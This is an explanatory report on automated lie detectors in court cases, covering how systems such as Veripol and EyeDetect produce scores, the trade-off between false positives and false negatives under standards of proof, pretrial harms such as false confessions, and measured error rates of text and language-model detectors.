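# Automated lie detection in court: the cost of false positives and the standards for its use

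## What is an automated lie detector, and how could one enter a court case?

An automated lie detector is a computer system that turns a person's words, voice, face, eye movements or bodily responses into a score for deception, without a human judging whether the person is lying. In a courtroom, for example, a camera and a microphone might record a witness testifying that she was at home on the night of a burglary, and a few seconds later a screen might show "deceptive, 82%".

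Commercial products already come close to this. TruthOrLie, an app for lawyers, flashed four red bars and the word "lie" over a 2007 interview in which the baseball player Alex Rodriguez denied using performance-enhancing drugs, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025). Rodriguez admitted the drug use years later. An MIT Technology Review reporter watched a demonstration of Silent Talker, a British system, in which a needle moved from green to red as a man on video gave false answers about stealing $50 (*Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse*, 2020).

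Automated lie detectors descend from the polygraph, which an American police officer, John Larson, developed about a century ago. The polygraph records blood pressure, pulse and breathing (later versions added sweating) while a human examiner asks the questions and reads the chart. Automated systems replace the examiner in reading the results, and often in asking the questions too. In September 2026 the Pentagon asked for $30.3 million to build an AI lie detector for vetting its own staff, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*. Ten days later, Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the responsible agency said its polygraph work did not include language models, face analysis or voice analysis.

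### How a detector arrives at a score

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard procedure for detectors that work from text. Researchers collect statements labelled true or false, convert them into numbers, train a model on the numbers, and use it to classify new statements. Detectors that work from faces or heartbeats follow much the same steps with different data. Veripol, which the Spanish National Police used from 2018 to 2024 to pick out false robbery reports, is a good example because it is simple.

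Veripol's developers began with 1,122 theft reports from 2015, 534 labelled "true" and 588 labelled "false", according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). Labels are supposed to be based on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a statement was in fact true. But a single reviewer classified all of Veripol's reports over two years, using his own judgement, as AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* recounts. In Heo and Hwang's *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (2025), some volunteers stole a ring from an office desk and others only cleaned the desk, and then all of them took a polygraph test about the theft, so the experimenters knew who was lying. Rada Mihalcea's group at the University of Michigan used 121 video clips from real court cases, where a defendant's testimony could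 be labelled deceitful because the trial ended in a guilty verdict, so a jury's mistake would make the label wrong too, as Popular Science's *Here's how an AI lie detector can tell when you're fibbing* explains.

The system then converts its input into numbers. Veripol's developers counted words and dropped any that appeared in under 1% or over 99% of the reports, since such words can hardly help separate true reports from false ones. Silent Talker tracks about 40 "channels", such as blink speed and head angle, many times a second. Newer text systems use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage.

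In training, a statistical procedure gave Veripol's remaining words their weights. "Lawyer", "insurance" and "barely" made a report more likely to be classed as false, while mentions of a bus, a number plate or a particular make of phone made it more likely to be classed as true. The software had no definition of a lie. It picked up whatever distinguished the two sets of examples, and those differences may have little to do with lying. Researchers at the University of Valencia pointed out that police officers, not complainants, had written the reports, so Veripol analysed the officers' prose. A person can read Veripol's weights, but the patterns in a system like Silent Talker are too complex to follow. Its developer Jim O'Shea told MIT Technology Review that no working theory was necessary: "We let the AI figure it out."

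To score a new statement, the software repeats the conversion and applies what it learned. The result is a number, often between 0 and 1. The software labels scores above a cut-off "deceptive" and scores below it "truthful". Some designers, such as Heo and Hwang, set two cut-offs and call everything between them inconclusive. The 82% on the courtroom screen is one of these scores. It measures how much more closely the witness's answer resembles the lies in the training examples than the honest statements. This differs from the probability that she is lying, which also depends on how common lies are among the people the court is testing.

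### What the different families measure

Computer-scored polygraphs are the oldest type of automated lie detector. The examinee still wears a blood pressure cuff, breathing belts and finger electrodes, but an algorithm scores the chart. Established examples are PolyScore, from Johns Hopkins University, and CPS, from the University of Utah. Eye trackers need no sensors on the body. According to KSL's *Can a test detect those lyin' eyes?*, EyeDetect, which the Utah company Converus sells, uses a computer to ask questions for up to half an hour and track small changes in the eyes. It relies on the theory that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, instead show people pictures of possible crime details and look for signs that they recognise the right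 one, so strictly speaking their test measures memory.

Voice analysis software looks for small changes in speech that stress supposedly produces. Most of its makers claim that it detects these "microtremors" but don't claim that it detects lies, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008). Face and video systems, such as Silent Talker and TruthOrLie, track expressions and movements, and some also track tone of voice.

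Text classifiers like Veripol work from words alone. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do the same job from a written instruction and perhaps a few examples, without a purpose-built training set. Some now take in video as well. *DecepGPT* (2026) tests its model on footage of real trials, and *DeceptionX* (2026) presents a model that explains its label by citing cues such as shifts of gaze and changes in vocal tone. A lawyer could challenge such an explanation, but the same model produces both the label and the explanation, so the explanation is not an independent check on the label. The last family, brain imaging, uses scanners that track blood flow in the brain (fMRI) or electrodes that record its electrical activity (EEG).

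These systems detect signals that may accompany lying, not lying itself. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by scientific advisers to the US government, describes the theory behind the polygraph, in which lying causes psychological arousal, arousal causes changes in the body, and the machine records those changes. Each step can fail. An honest person who fears a false accusation is also aroused, and bodily responses to arousal vary from person to person. EyeDetect relies on mental effort instead of arousal, but it makes the same kind of inference, and eye measurements are no more specific to lying than pulse is. Celniak and colleagues cite research in which pupils widened both when people hid what they knew and when they revealed it. Judee Burgoon, a researcher at a company that sells a lie-detection kiosk for airports, told MIT Technology Review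 that such systems "cannot directly measure deceit".

Some courtroom software has a similar purpose but works differently. Wexler, a London company, sells a tool that compares a witness's answers with the case documents and flags possible contradictions, and researchers are building a comparable system in Stanford Law School's *Detecting Deceptive Behavior in Court Hearings and Cross-Examinations*. A lawyer can open the document and see whether the contradiction is real. A score based on someone's face or pupils can't be checked this way, so the problem of false accusation is hardest with these scores.

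### How a score could reach the court

The most direct way for an automated lie detector's score to enter a court case is for a party to offer it as evidence. In the EyeDetect cases so far, that party has been the defendant. ABA Journal's *Law prof sees uphill climb for admission of EyeDetect lie-detecting technology* describes how John Rael got his passing result before a New Mexico jury in 2018. Several Utah men charged with sexual crimes have since tried to do the same. Defendants have little reason to offer a test they failed, so prosecutors in these cases worry about guilty defendants who pass.

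A judge could also consult a detector privately, running recorded testimony through it while deciding the case. Unless the judge disclosed this, neither side could challenge the result. Jurors could instead watch a live display while the witness speaks, as in the opening scene. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* (2023) discusses the same idea for arbitration, where private adjudicators decide the case instead of a court, and expresses doubt that they would allow it if the witness objected.

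Police and lawyers can use a detector long before any trial, and its score can affect a case without being presented in court. In 2019 Spanish police ran 49,702 complaints through Veripol and, using other means as well, concluded that 2,338 were false. If police dismiss a robbery report as false, the robbery may never be prosecuted. In the United States, one maker of voice analysis software claimed more than 1,400 law enforcement agencies as users, and the National Institute of Justice mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that relied on such programs. Lawyers can use TruthOrLie in depositions, the sworn questioning that precedes a civil trial. Its founder, Michael Breyer, told Bloomberg Government that a high lie rating would lead a lawyer to ask follow-up questions on that point.

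A lie detector test taken during an investigation can also become evidence at trial. In 2006 Emmanuel Mervilus, whom police in New Jersey accused of a knifepoint robbery, offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence. His mother died in the days before the test, and he failed it. The lieutenant who had run the test told the jury that the device was a reliable "truth indicator", and the jury convicted him. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2011, and a second jury acquitted him after 40 minutes. A human examiner ran this test, but an automated score could reach a jury the same way.

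Detectors can also enter a case after the verdict. Some US states already use EyeDetect to monitor sex offenders on parole, according to KSL, and a sentencing judge could in principle use a test to check a defendant's claim that the offence was a one-off.

### The vocabulary of error

Suppose 200 speakers, 100 honest and 100 lying, each make one statement. The National Research Council worked out how a moderately accurate test would sort such people at different cut-offs. "Moderately accurate" here means that a randomly chosen liar would score higher than a randomly chosen honest speaker about eight times in ten.

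| | High cut-off: labelled deceptive | High cut-off: labelled truthful | Low cut-off: labelled deceptive | Low cut-off: labelled truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honest speakers | 12 | 88 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 lying speakers | 50 | 50 | 88 | 12 |

A false positive is an honest statement that the detector labels deceptive, and a false negative is a lie that it labels truthful. The high cut-off produces 12 false positives and 50 false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements labeled deceptive, here 12%. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of lies labeled deceptive, here 50%.

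With the same test, lowering the cut-off catches 38 more liars but also accuses 38 more honest people. Both settings sort 138 of the 200 speakers correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 69% accuracy for either one, even though the lower one accuses about four times as many honest people. A court therefore learns very little about the risk to an honest witness from the accuracy figure alone. The National Research Council describes cut-offs as policy choices and says they should vary with the purpose of the test. When a test is used in court, a company's engineers will have chosen the cut-off unless someone else has set it.

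The table contains equal numbers of honest and lying speakers only for convenience. In practice, the base rate, meaning the share of statements that are lies, can be hard to determine. Veripol's developers estimated it at 57% for robbery reports, using figures from the police department that was best at uncovering false ones. AlgorithmWatch points out that official statistics for 2015 put the share at one in 25. Only honest speakers can produce false positives, so a detector that seems tolerable under the developers' estimate would flag many more innocent people if the official figure were right.

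The standard of proof is how sure a court must be before it decides against a party. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil disputes a claim only has to be more likely true than not. A detector's cut-off has no fixed relation to either standard. An error by the detector also doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, since a jury that hears a false positive may disregard it and acquit.

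Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all, as distinct from how much weight it then gives that evidence. A New Mexico rule at issue in the state Supreme Court's *Kevin Lee, et al. v. Hon. Lourdes Martinez, et al* (2004) lets trial judges admit, on certain conditions, a polygraph examiner's opinion on whether a witness was truthful. Jurors who hear that opinion may still give it no weight. Admissibility rules apply to what someone offers as evidence, so a score that only steers an investigation does not have to satisfy them. The Spanish Interior Ministry eventually gave Veripol's lack of validity in judicial proceedings as the reason for dropping it, but the police had already put around 84,000 complaints through the system by October 2020, four years before they stopped using it.

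## Why is calling an honest person a liar the worse error in court?

Whoever sets a lie detector's cut-off has to decide how many missed liars to accept to avoid one false accusation. Criminal courts have long made the same kind of choice about verdicts. If a court demands stronger proof, it convicts fewer innocent people but also acquits more guilty ones, and the law accepts the extra acquittals. That preference is the main reason to regard false positives as a detector's worse error in court. It applies fully when the speaker is the defendant, but when the speaker is a prosecution witness, it usually makes a missed lie the worse error.

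### Ten guilty people and one innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, trace the idea back to biblical times. They date its first use by the US Supreme Court to 1895, when the justices relied on it to explain the presumption of innocence, which requires the state to prove its case. Few people take the number ten literally. Joel Johnson remarks in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* (2016) that nobody wants courts to engineer exactly ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

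The U.S. Supreme Court made the preference a constitutional rule in *In re Winship* (1970). In 1967 a New York family court judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence left reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that guilt was more likely than not, and the boy went to a training school for an initial 18 months. The Supreme Court majority reversed the decision, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, for children as well as adults. The majority reasoned that the accused may lose his liberty and that a conviction is certain to stigmatise him.

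Justice John Harlan wrote separately to explain why standards of proof differ. No judge or juror can know what happened, only believe it more or less strongly, so some verdicts will be wrong. The standard of proof influences how often those errors favour each side. Harlan concluded that the standard should depend on how bad each error is. In a lawsuit over money, a mistake in favour of one side is no more serious than a mistake in favour of the other. In a criminal case, he wrote, it is "far worse to convict an innocent man" than to free a guilty one.

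### From a preference to a threshold

Harlan cited a 1968 paper by the law professor John Kaplan, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits Kaplan and Alan Cullison, who published a year later, with bringing decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty) to standards of proof. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, summarize the core of Kaplan's argument.

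Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, given all the evidence. Let C1 be the cost of convicting an innocent person and C2 the cost of acquitting a guilty one. If the jury convicts, there is a probability of 1 − P that the defendant is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − P) × C1. If the jury acquits, the expected cost is P × C2. Convicting is the better choice only when

P × C2 > (1 − P) × C1

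Adding P × C1 to both sides and dividing by C1 + C2 gives

P > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the usual civil standard.

Suppose convicting an innocent person does 10 units of harm and acquitting a guilty person does 1. If jurors are 80% sure of guilt in each of 100 cases, convicting everyone punishes about 20 innocent people, which does 200 units of harm. Acquitting everyone frees about 80 guilty people, which does 80 units. Acquitting does less harm, even though each defendant is probably guilty. If the jurors are 95% sure, convicting does 50 units of harm and acquitting does 95, so they should convict.

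The MIT notes explain why it is plausible that both kinds of error are equally serious in civil cases. After an accident somebody has to bear the loss, and a court that refuses compensation leaves it with the victim. A criminal court, by contrast, can decline to punish anyone.

The threshold for conviction depends only on the ratio between the harm of a wrongful conviction and the harm of a wrongful acquittal. This creates a problem for the common view that severe sentences justify a high standard. Epps (2016), in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, quotes the law professor Louis Kaplow, who argues that wrongful acquittals are also more troubling where punishments are severe, and that multiplying both harms by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. Günther (2026) disagrees in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. He argues that a wrongly acquitted defendant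 receives no punishment, so the harm of that error stays fixed while the harm of a wrongful conviction grows with the sentence.

Günther writes the threshold for conviction as s/(s + 1), where s is how many times worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. As an illustration, he counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity. Thirty years for murder then gives s = 10 and a threshold of 0.91, the same as Blackstone's. But a four-year sentence gives a threshold of about 0.57, barely above the civil standard. That seems too low for proof beyond reasonable doubt, so either the scale is wrong or sentence length alone can't justify the standard.

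Kaplan's formula also leaves out the value of correct verdicts. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), and other critics objected that convicting a guilty person and acquitting an innocent one may not be equally valuable, and that a difference would change the threshold. Günther replies that both verdicts give the defendant exactly what he deserves, so neither has a cost.

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a threshold of 0.91 can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell guilty from innocent defendants and how many defendants are guilty. For example, if juries were rightly 95% sure that each of 100 defendants was guilty, they would convict them all. About five convictions would be wrongful, and there would be no wrongful acquittals.

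A detector's score can't be compared with 0.91 either, because the score is not a probability of guilt. Working out how far a score should move P takes a separate calculation, which Tribe worried jurors would skip. He argued that when only one piece of evidence is a number, it tends to dwarf everything that is hard to quantify. In many trials, the detector's score would be the only number about anyone's honesty.

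### How much worse is a wrongful conviction?

The philosopher Larry Laudan thinks the law greatly exaggerates the difference in harm between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2018), he measures both errors by the harm they do to innocent people. He estimates that a wrongly acquitted serial offender commits about 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison. A wrongful conviction counts as 2.2 harms, one to the prisoner and 1.2 from the real culprit, who remains free. Putting these figures into Kaplan's formula gives a conviction threshold of about 65%. First-time offenders reoffend at about a third of the rate, which raises the threshold to about 85%. Laudan therefore wants to keep reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and adopt a lower standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for repeat offenders.

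In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), Laudan argued that a legal system should compare an innocent person's risk of wrongful conviction with the risk of becoming the victim of someone whom a court wrongly acquitted. Walen (2017), in a review of Laudan's later book *The Law's Flaws*, reports Laudan's estimates for violent crime in the United States. The yearly risk of wrongful conviction is 1 in 22,700, and the yearly risk of attack by a wrongly released felon is 1 in 2,300. Laudan also calculates that a standard strict enough to spare 1,000 more innocent defendants would free some 40,000 guilty ones, who would go on to harm about 48,000 people.

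Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, disputes both how Laudan counts errors and how he weighs them. Nobody knows how often courts convict the innocent or free the guilty, because in most cases there is no independent way to establish the truth. Laudan's "false acquittals" also include many cases that prosecutors dropped before trial. His method gives every violent crime the same weight as a wrongful conviction, although violent crimes range from murder to an unwanted shove. Findley thinks most people would rather suffer all but the most serious crimes than go to prison for something they hadn't done.

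Findley also argues, without relying on numbers, that a wrongful conviction is certain to harm a particular person, while a wrongful acquittal harms future victims only if the freed person offends again, and many will not. Walen objects because he thinks that causing harm is somewhat worse than allowing it and that courts exist first to hold guilty people to account. If a court lowered the standard of proof because locking someone up would be useful, it would be punishing that person for being dangerous, whether or not they were guilty. A commentator on the law review site Jotwell criticizes the arithmetic in earlier work by Laudan and Ronald Allen for paying little attention to who bears each risk.

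Laudan narrows the gap between the two errors but accepts that a wrongful conviction is worse, by his figures about 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The size of the gap still matters a great deal for lie detection. If a 65% probability of guilt were enough to convict a repeat offender, a single "deceptive" label could settle many cases that the reasonable-doubt standard would leave open.

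Epps had raised a different objection in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015). Blackstone's maxim became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes. Epps argued that its modern defenders still reason from the single case, when they ought to ask how a strong preference for acquittals affects the whole system. That preference may lead to harsher sentences, because a state that convicts fewer offenders can make up the lost deterrence by punishing each one more severely. Innocent people who are still convicted then serve longer. It may also increase crime, which means more trials and perhaps more wrongful convictions in total, even if each trial is less likely to produce one. People who believe that courts almost never convict the innocent may also treat former prisoners more harshly.

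Several of these effects are speculative, as Epps later acknowledged. The law professors John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur replied that, according to research on happiness, having a conviction affects well-being far more than the length of the sentence does. If so, sparing some innocent people a conviction would outweigh longer sentences for others. Johnson argued that many of the pressures on police, prosecutors and legislators would exist under any standard. In 2016 Epps conceded that he had not shown that Blackstone's principle harms the innocent on balance, and he called any change to the system premature. He stood by his point about method, which also applies to lie detectors, because a rule admitting them would change how suspects, police and prosecutors behave long before a jury sees a score.

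The public is much less committed than the law to the principle that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. When older surveys offered only a choice between the two errors, 74% of Americans said convicting the innocent was worse. When Garrett and Mitchell added the option "equally bad" and asked more than 12,000 people, 61% picked it. Only 25% said wrongful convictions do more harm to society, and 14% said wrongful acquittals do. During jury selection in one Texas trial, 49 of 61 prospective jurors disagreed with Blackstone's ratio.

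These attitudes affect verdicts. In one study that Garrett and Mitchell describe, mock jurors all saw the same evidence. Of those most concerned to avoid wrongful acquittals, 58% voted to convict, compared with 25% of those most concerned to avoid wrongful convictions. A judge who admits a detector's result and then instructs jurors on reasonable doubt is relying on people who mostly do not share the view behind the instruction, that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Garrett and Mitchell suggest stricter limits on prosecution evidence and tougher screening of cases before trial, since neither depends on the jurors' values.

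### When the detector is wrong and the verdict is right

A lie detector can misjudge a statement without the court reaching a wrong verdict, and the reverse is also possible. A guilty man may truthfully testify that he has never owned a gun. If the detector labels him deceptive and the jury convicts, the verdict is right despite the detector's error. An innocent man may lie about where he was on the night of the crime to hide an affair. If the detector catches the lie and the jury treats it as proof of guilt, a correct detection leads to a wrongful conviction.

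Mistaken witnesses cause a similar problem. An eyewitness who sincerely identifies the wrong man is not lying, so a perfect detector would label her truthful, and jurors might then trust her mistake more. A more accurate detector would not prevent the wrongful convictions in these last two examples.

When a detector's error affects the verdict, the side it favors depends on who is speaking. The table assumes that the speaker's side should win if the speaker is honest and lose if the speaker is lying.

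| Speaker | False positive: honest speaker labelled deceptive | False negative: lying speaker labelled truthful | Error that costs more in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant who denies the crime | Pushes towards convicting an innocent person | Pushes towards acquitting a guilty person | False positive |
| Defence witness, such as an alibi witness | Discredits a true alibi and pushes towards wrongful conviction | Supports a false alibi and pushes towards wrongful acquittal | False positive |
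| Complainant | Pushes towards wrongful acquittal, and a victim meets disbelief | Pushes towards convicting someone on a false accusation | False negative |
| Prosecution informant | Discredits true evidence and pushes towards wrongful acquittal | Supports invented evidence and pushes towards wrongful conviction | False negative |
| Party to a civil case | A rightful claim or defence may fail | A wrongful claim or defence may succeed | Roughly equal |
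| Asylum applicant | Pushes towards returning a person to danger | Pushes towards protecting someone who does not qualify | False positive |

Informants are the clearest exception to the idea that false positives are worse. Findley describes wrongful convictions in which a prosecutor who was sure of the defendant's guilt, but lacked enough proof, used doubtful supporting testimony from an informant. If a detector labels such a witness truthful, it strengthens the evidence that jurors most need to doubt.

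Complainants are a harder case because a false positive harms them directly as well as through the verdict. If a system like Veripol wrongly flags a complainant's report, they could be accused of filing a false one. As with any other defendant, the false positive then makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

In a civil case the two parties often tell opposite stories, so calling the honest one deceptive has the same effect as calling the dishonest one truthful. Wrongly ruling for one party can still be worse than wrongly ruling for the other, and American courts require clear and convincing evidence for some civil claims, including fraud.

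Even outside criminal law, one kind of error can do much more harm than the other, as deportation cases show. In a footnote to *Winship*, the Supreme Court recalled its 1966 ruling that the government must support deportation with "clear, unequivocal, and convincing evidence" because the consequences can be so drastic. In asylum cases, however, the applicant usually has to establish the claim, often with little evidence beyond testimony. A false positive may then decide the case because there is no other evidence to offset it.

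These cases suggest a precise condition. Suppose a false positive raises the chance that the speaker's side wrongly loses by an amount a, and a false negative raises the chance that it wrongly wins by an amount b. Let h be the harm that the speaker suffers from the accusation of lying, whatever the verdict. One false positive then costs more than one false negative when

a × (cost of wrongly losing) + h > b × (cost of wrongly winning)

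Under Blackstone's ratio, one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals. If either error shifts the chance of a wrong verdict by ten percentage points, the harm of a false positive for a defendant, measured in wrongful acquittals, is 1.0 plus h, and that of a false negative is 0.1. For a prosecution witness, a false positive does 0.1 plus h of harm and a false negative does 1.0.

A false positive on a complainant would therefore be the worse error only if h were above 0.9, so that the accusation harmed the complainant almost as much as a wrongful acquittal. Under Laudan's figures for serial offenders, h would only have to exceed about a twelfth of the harm of a wrongful acquittal. Anyone who thinks that falsely labelling a rape complainant "deceptive" is worse than falsely labelling one "truthful" has to give up Blackstone's ratio, or believe that being falsely labelled a liar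 is extremely harmful, or believe that juries react more strongly to "deceptive" than to "truthful".

False positives are worse than false negatives for defendants, for witnesses who support them and for most asylum applicants. They are usually less serious than false negatives for prosecution witnesses, and slightly more serious in an ordinary civil case because of h. These comparisons are between one false positive and one false negative, so a limit on the false positive rate also has to take account of how many speakers are honest and how many are lying.

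No single cut-off can suit everyone who testifies in a criminal trial. The high cut-off in the National Research Council's example may suit defendants, but it would also label half of all lying informants truthful. The low one would catch most of those informants but label half of all honest defendants liars. A court could use a different cut-off for each side, or bar the prosecution from relying on a "truthful" label. Either rule would look lopsided to jurors, but the standard of proof also favors defendants, to protect the innocent.

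Changing the cut-off reduces one error by increasing the other. Findley argues that reformers should look first for changes that reduce both, by making investigations and trials better at telling the guilty from the innocent. The best argument for a lie detector is that, if it separated liars from honest people better than a court already does, it could also protect more innocent people while convicting more guilty ones.

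The harm from a false positive also depends on who controls the test. If the defendant decides whether to offer the result, as John Rael did with EyeDetect in New Mexico, an honest defendant who fails can keep the result from the jury, and the main risk to the verdict comes from guilty defendants who pass. False positives become dangerous again once the prosecution can use a failed test or learns of it some other way.

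### Harm before any verdict

A false positive can do most of its damage before trial. According to Findley, guilty pleas produce more than 95% of convictions in the United States. In the federal courts in 2012, they accounted for 85,774 of 87,908 convictions. No jury applies the reasonable doubt standard in these cases, so the law's main protection against convicting the innocent affects them only indirectly.

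Economists who study plea bargaining assume that both sides start from the sentence they expect after a trial and discount it by the chance of acquittal. In Findley's example, an expected sentence of 20 years and an 80% chance of conviction make 16 years a rational deal. Suppose both sides put the chance of conviction at 50%, then raised it to 80% after the defendant failed a lie detector test. The rational deal would rise from 10 years to 16, for an innocent defendant as much as for a guilty one. Findley notes that real bargaining is messier.

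A test result can influence plea bargaining even if a judge would never admit it, because the prosecutor may believe it. Findley cites research by Jon Gould and colleagues, who found that a weak prosecution case is one factor associated with wrongful convictions. They suggest that prosecutors who are convinced of guilt but lack proof sometimes fail to hand over evidence that helps the defence, or turn to dubious witnesses. A failed test could make a prosecutor more certain of guilt without adding usable proof.

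Findley also describes how hard it can be for innocent people to refuse a deal. Evan Zimmerman, a Wisconsin man, had served three years of a life sentence for murder when new evidence of his innocence led a court to throw out the conviction. Prosecutors offered to release him for time served if he accepted a plea. He refused, and they eventually dropped the charges. But ProPublica found at least ten cases over 19 years in the city and county of Baltimore in which prisoners with viable claims of innocence accepted such deals.

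A failed test can also lead to a false confession. In 1990 police in Peekskill, New York, had 16-year-old Jeffrey Deskovic take a polygraph test about a classmate's murder, told him he had failed, and obtained a confession. A jury convicted him even though DNA from the victim's body was not his. He spent almost 16 years in prison before a match in a DNA database identified the killer.

Rules on admissibility offer little protection here, because jurors can hear a confession even where the law bars them from hearing about the test that prompted it. An automated detector might add to the pressure to confess, since a suspect can accuse a human examiner of bias but may find it harder to argue with a computer. No experiment in these sources compares the pressure from automated detectors with that from human examiners.

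A computer's judgment can seem more independent than it is. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024), in *Polygraph-based deception detection and machine learning*, criticise a proposal to apply machine learning to polygraph screening results in which human interviewers had decided who was being deceptive. They warn that such research can lend legitimacy to a method without scientific validity. A system trained on interviewers' conclusions learns to reproduce their mistakes. If police then used it on a suspect's interview, they could mistake a repetition of other interviewers' suspicions for independent confirmation of their own.

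Police, prosecutors or jurors may also treat a refusal to take a test as a sign of guilt. American law limits a similar inference by barring prosecutors from commenting on a defendant's silence at trial, though Walen lists this ban among the rules that Laudan would revise. An innocent person can have good reason to refuse. Even at the National Research Council's high cut-off, 12 of 100 honest speakers fail, and someone who is frightened or unwell may fear a higher chance of failing. If refusal counts as evidence of guilt, innocent people are at risk whether or not they take the test.

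The pressure to take a test would grow as testing became more common. If most honest people agreed to a test to clear themselves, those who refused would look more suspicious, and more honest people would feel obliged to agree. A voluntary test could become nearly compulsory without any change in the law. To prevent this, a court would have to keep refusals as well as results from the jury, and it still could not control what police and prosecutors inferred from a refusal.

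## How often do current systems call honest people liars?

The National Research Council's figure of 12 in 100 honest speakers failing at a high cut-off comes from a worked example, not from measurements of a particular machine. In published tests, the share of honest statements that a system labels deceptive ranges from under 1% to about 80%, and a small change in the instructions or the subject matter can move one system most of the way across that range. Many studies report overall accuracy but not the false positive rate, which readers can sometimes calculate from other figures and sometimes only put limits on.

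### The human baseline

Courts already rely on people to judge honesty, so human accuracy is the natural comparison. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 61% of honest statements and caught 47% of lies.

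People wrongly disbelieved 39% of honest speakers. Psychologists call people "truth-biased" because they accept more statements than they reject, which protects honest speakers a little. But people were poor at telling the two groups apart, since they disbelieved 47% of liars, only eight percentage points more than honest speakers.

In an even mix of liars and honest speakers, accuracy depends only on the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. It equals 50% plus half that gap, so here it is 54%.

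### Software that reads words

The largest body of evidence on automated systems concerns those that work from text. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this research, covering 289 reports and 6,136 models, and could pool results from 3,653 of the models. The pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) on test sets in which half the statements were lies. The review covers research through the end of 2025, except that one database was last searched in March 2025.

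An accuracy of 74.4% means the software flagged liars about 49 percentage points more often than honest people, six times the human gap. The share of honest people it accused is less clear, because Loconte and colleagues pooled only accuracy, the measure the underlying reports gave most often. If the errors fell equally on liars and honest speakers, the false positive rate would be 25.6%, or about one honest person in four. But the same accuracy is compatible with a false positive rate of zero, if the software missed about half the lies, or 51%, if it caught them all.

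Older methods have similar accuracy. Coders who score transcripts by hand for features like richness of detail average about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying more mentally taxing reach about 71%. Loconte and colleagues conclude that detecting lies from words has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which current research practices are unlikely to raise. Newer software has barely improved accuracy. Embeddings were 1.5 percentage points more accurate than simple word and grammar counts. Transformers, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to spotting lies, were 3.5 points more accurate than traditional statistical models. Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than the traditional models, perhaps because researchers mostly gave them written instructions instead of training them for the task.

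"Ceiling" may be too strong a word for an average. Some models do much better on particular material, and many of the thousands of models averaged were experiments not built to perform as well as possible, so the average does not limit what a good model could do. It does show what a court should expect of a typical model, and there are reasons to think that even 74.4% overstates how well these models perform.

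Researchers tested only 23.96% of the models on a different dataset from the one used for training, and accuracy was 4.7 points lower in those tests. About 42% of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and a quarter used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews in those collections came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so software can score well by recognising where a text came from. Only 12.46% of the reports used fully verifiable lies and truths, such as descriptions of an object or accounts of a staged crime.

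After adjusting for other differences, Loconte and colleagues also estimate an accuracy of 80.5% for online experiments and 62.0% for offline ones, though the offline estimate has a wide interval of 45% to 76%. They suggest that online studies benefit from larger training sets. But offline experiments, which are often face-to-face interviews, more closely resemble a witness answering questions in a room. If the offline error rate were the same for honest people and liars, the false positive rate would be 38%, about the same as for unaided people.

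The software also performs poorly when liars are rare. For test sets in which nine in ten statements were of one kind, the expected accuracy was 83.6%, while giving every statement the more common label would have scored 90%. If most people who testify are honest, labeling every statement truthful could be more accurate than using a typical model, and it would never call an honest witness a liar.

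### Large language models

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that three early chatbots judged between 67% and 99% of statements true, depending on the wording of the question. When the question was worded neutrally, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 0.25% of honest statements but caught only about 1% of lies, because it judged nearly every statement true.

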